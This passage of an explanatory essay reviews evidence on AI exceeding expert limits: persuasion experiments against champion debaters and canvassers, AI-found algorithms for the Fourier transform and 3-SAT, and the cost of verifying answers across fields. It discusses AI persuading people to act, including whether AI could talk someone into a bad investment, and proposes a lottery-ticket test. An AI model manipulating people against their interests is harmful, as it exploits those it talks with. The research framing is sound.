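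#### AI against champion debaters

These experiments didn't compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, using text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

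| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could use it to talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

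The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

That result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Speed, which they see as the main human handicap, seems to account for the whole gap, but they didn't expect it to matter in persuasion. AI's advantage may be smaller in speech, because the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute and people usually speak at well over 100.

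#### Actions, and what they cost

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

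Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the AI's effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to do something they already favoured, which is close to the opposite of getting them to act against their own interest.

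The last experiment in the comparison with experts comes closest to testing the prediction. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The donors did give something up, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that charity is a weak test, and canvassers who normally speak to people may be at a disadvantage in writing.

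*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier research has mostly covered public policy, with participants in the US and UK. We know much less about whether AI could talk someone into a bad investment, for example.

The prediction therefore remains largely untested in its strict form. The evidence so far is against the broader idea that trained people are already near the limit in persuasion. In text conversations about policy, experts had at least four points of headroom, and might prove to have had more if the same AI used a better strategy.

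A researcher could test the strict version with small stakes. Each participant would get £20, and the persuader would try to get them to exchange it for a lottery ticket worth £5 on average, with the odds shown. The score would be the share who accepted, compared with the share in a group that nobody tried to persuade. Trained salespeople and AI would have the same amount of time and rules about lying. Participants who made the exchange could get their £20 back afterwards.

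### Mathematics and computing: limits that nobody had proved

Mathematicians, unlike forecasters, can prove a ceiling. An unproven limit in mathematics is only an opinion, even if almost every expert shares it. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show the difference between a proven limit and a shared opinion.

#### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a signal, such as a sound recording, contains. Calculating this directly takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million.

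For about 60 years, nobody found a method with a better growth rate. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The mathematician David Harvey said in a note that month that experts had widely believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

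Seven weeks later, OpenAI determined the minimum number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model, in which a program may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that this minimum is about n × √(log n). The program Lean has checked the proof.

For a million measurements, the formula gives about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. Such formulas ignore constant multipliers, so the new method could still be slower on a real computer. But the proof sets a ceiling on how much the growth rate can be improved, because it covers every possible method within the model, including undiscovered ones.

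A proof that a problem needs a minimum number of operations holds only under its own assumptions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the Fourier transform needs about n log n operations if the constants can't exceed a fixed size. His proof is still correct, so the faster method must use larger constants. Anyone who forgot that condition would have mistaken the theorem for a limit on every method.

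#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second limit concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about yes-or-no choices, such as whom to invite to a party. Each condition mentions three people, as in "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl", and at least one of the three parts must be true. The puzzle is to decide whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With 100 potential guests, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists.

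Methods faster than trying every list have existed for decades, but their worst-case running time still grew exponentially, multiplying by some fixed factor with each extra guest. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from around 2000, was the conjecture that no method could avoid this. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*.

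Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and says that an internal model had found the main algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, by proving theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast solution". The theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard, and most of these supposed limits now need a new argument.

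Decades of failure by able people were some evidence for both limits, but people who share the same methods can all get stuck at the same point, as with forecasters. Not every limit has been broken. P versus NP, the more famous question of whether puzzles like 3-SAT have a truly fast solution, is still open.

#### Counting the successes and the failures

Two examples could just be the ones that made the news. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) avoids much of this bias by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then checking how many have been solved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four.

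Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving something true.

Most of these problems never involved a claimed ceiling, since mathematicians generally expected somebody to solve them one day. The count is therefore better evidence of the speed of progress than of broken limits. Still, a forecast of four solutions a year, based on the record up to 2025, would have been badly wrong.

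### What it costs to check an answer

A single correct algorithm was enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a computer could check it. AI can produce a huge number of wrong ideas in mathematics at little cost, provided that something reliably picks out the right ones. The other fields have slower or noisier checks:

| Claim | How to check it | Typical time | New measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|
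| A formal proof is correct | A proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | None |
| A written proof is correct | Expert referees | Days to months | None |
| A conversation changed someone's opinion | A survey before and after | Minutes | Answers from volunteers |
| A forecast for the next few months was good | Wait for the event | Weeks to months | Usually none beyond public records |
| A designed protein binds its target | A laboratory test | Days to weeks | Yes |
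| A drug helps patients | Clinical trials | Years | Yes |

Mathematicians can check answers fairly quickly even by hand. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private. About 30 expert referees marked the answers in a week, without knowing who had produced them.

The last column of the table matters as much as the time. Everything needed to solve a problem in mathematics is in its statement and in what mathematicians have already proved, so an AI can keep working for as long as its developers will pay for the computing, without waiting for missing facts. Forecasters need outside facts, but news organisations and statistical offices already publish most of them, and later publish the answers. Persuasion studies need people, but researchers can recruit thousands online.

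In most of biology, getting the missing data requires an experiment. If existing data leave several answers open, more computation won't let a virtual cell model determine how a nerve cell responds to losing a particular gene. Results from mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI can find methods people have missed, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for missing measurements.

The contrast has exceptions. Protein structure prediction and deep mutational scanning are closer to the top of the table than clinical research is, and some forecasts take longer to check than a drug trial takes to run. Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.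 The three estimates may agree because they are right or because they rest on the same assumptions, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.
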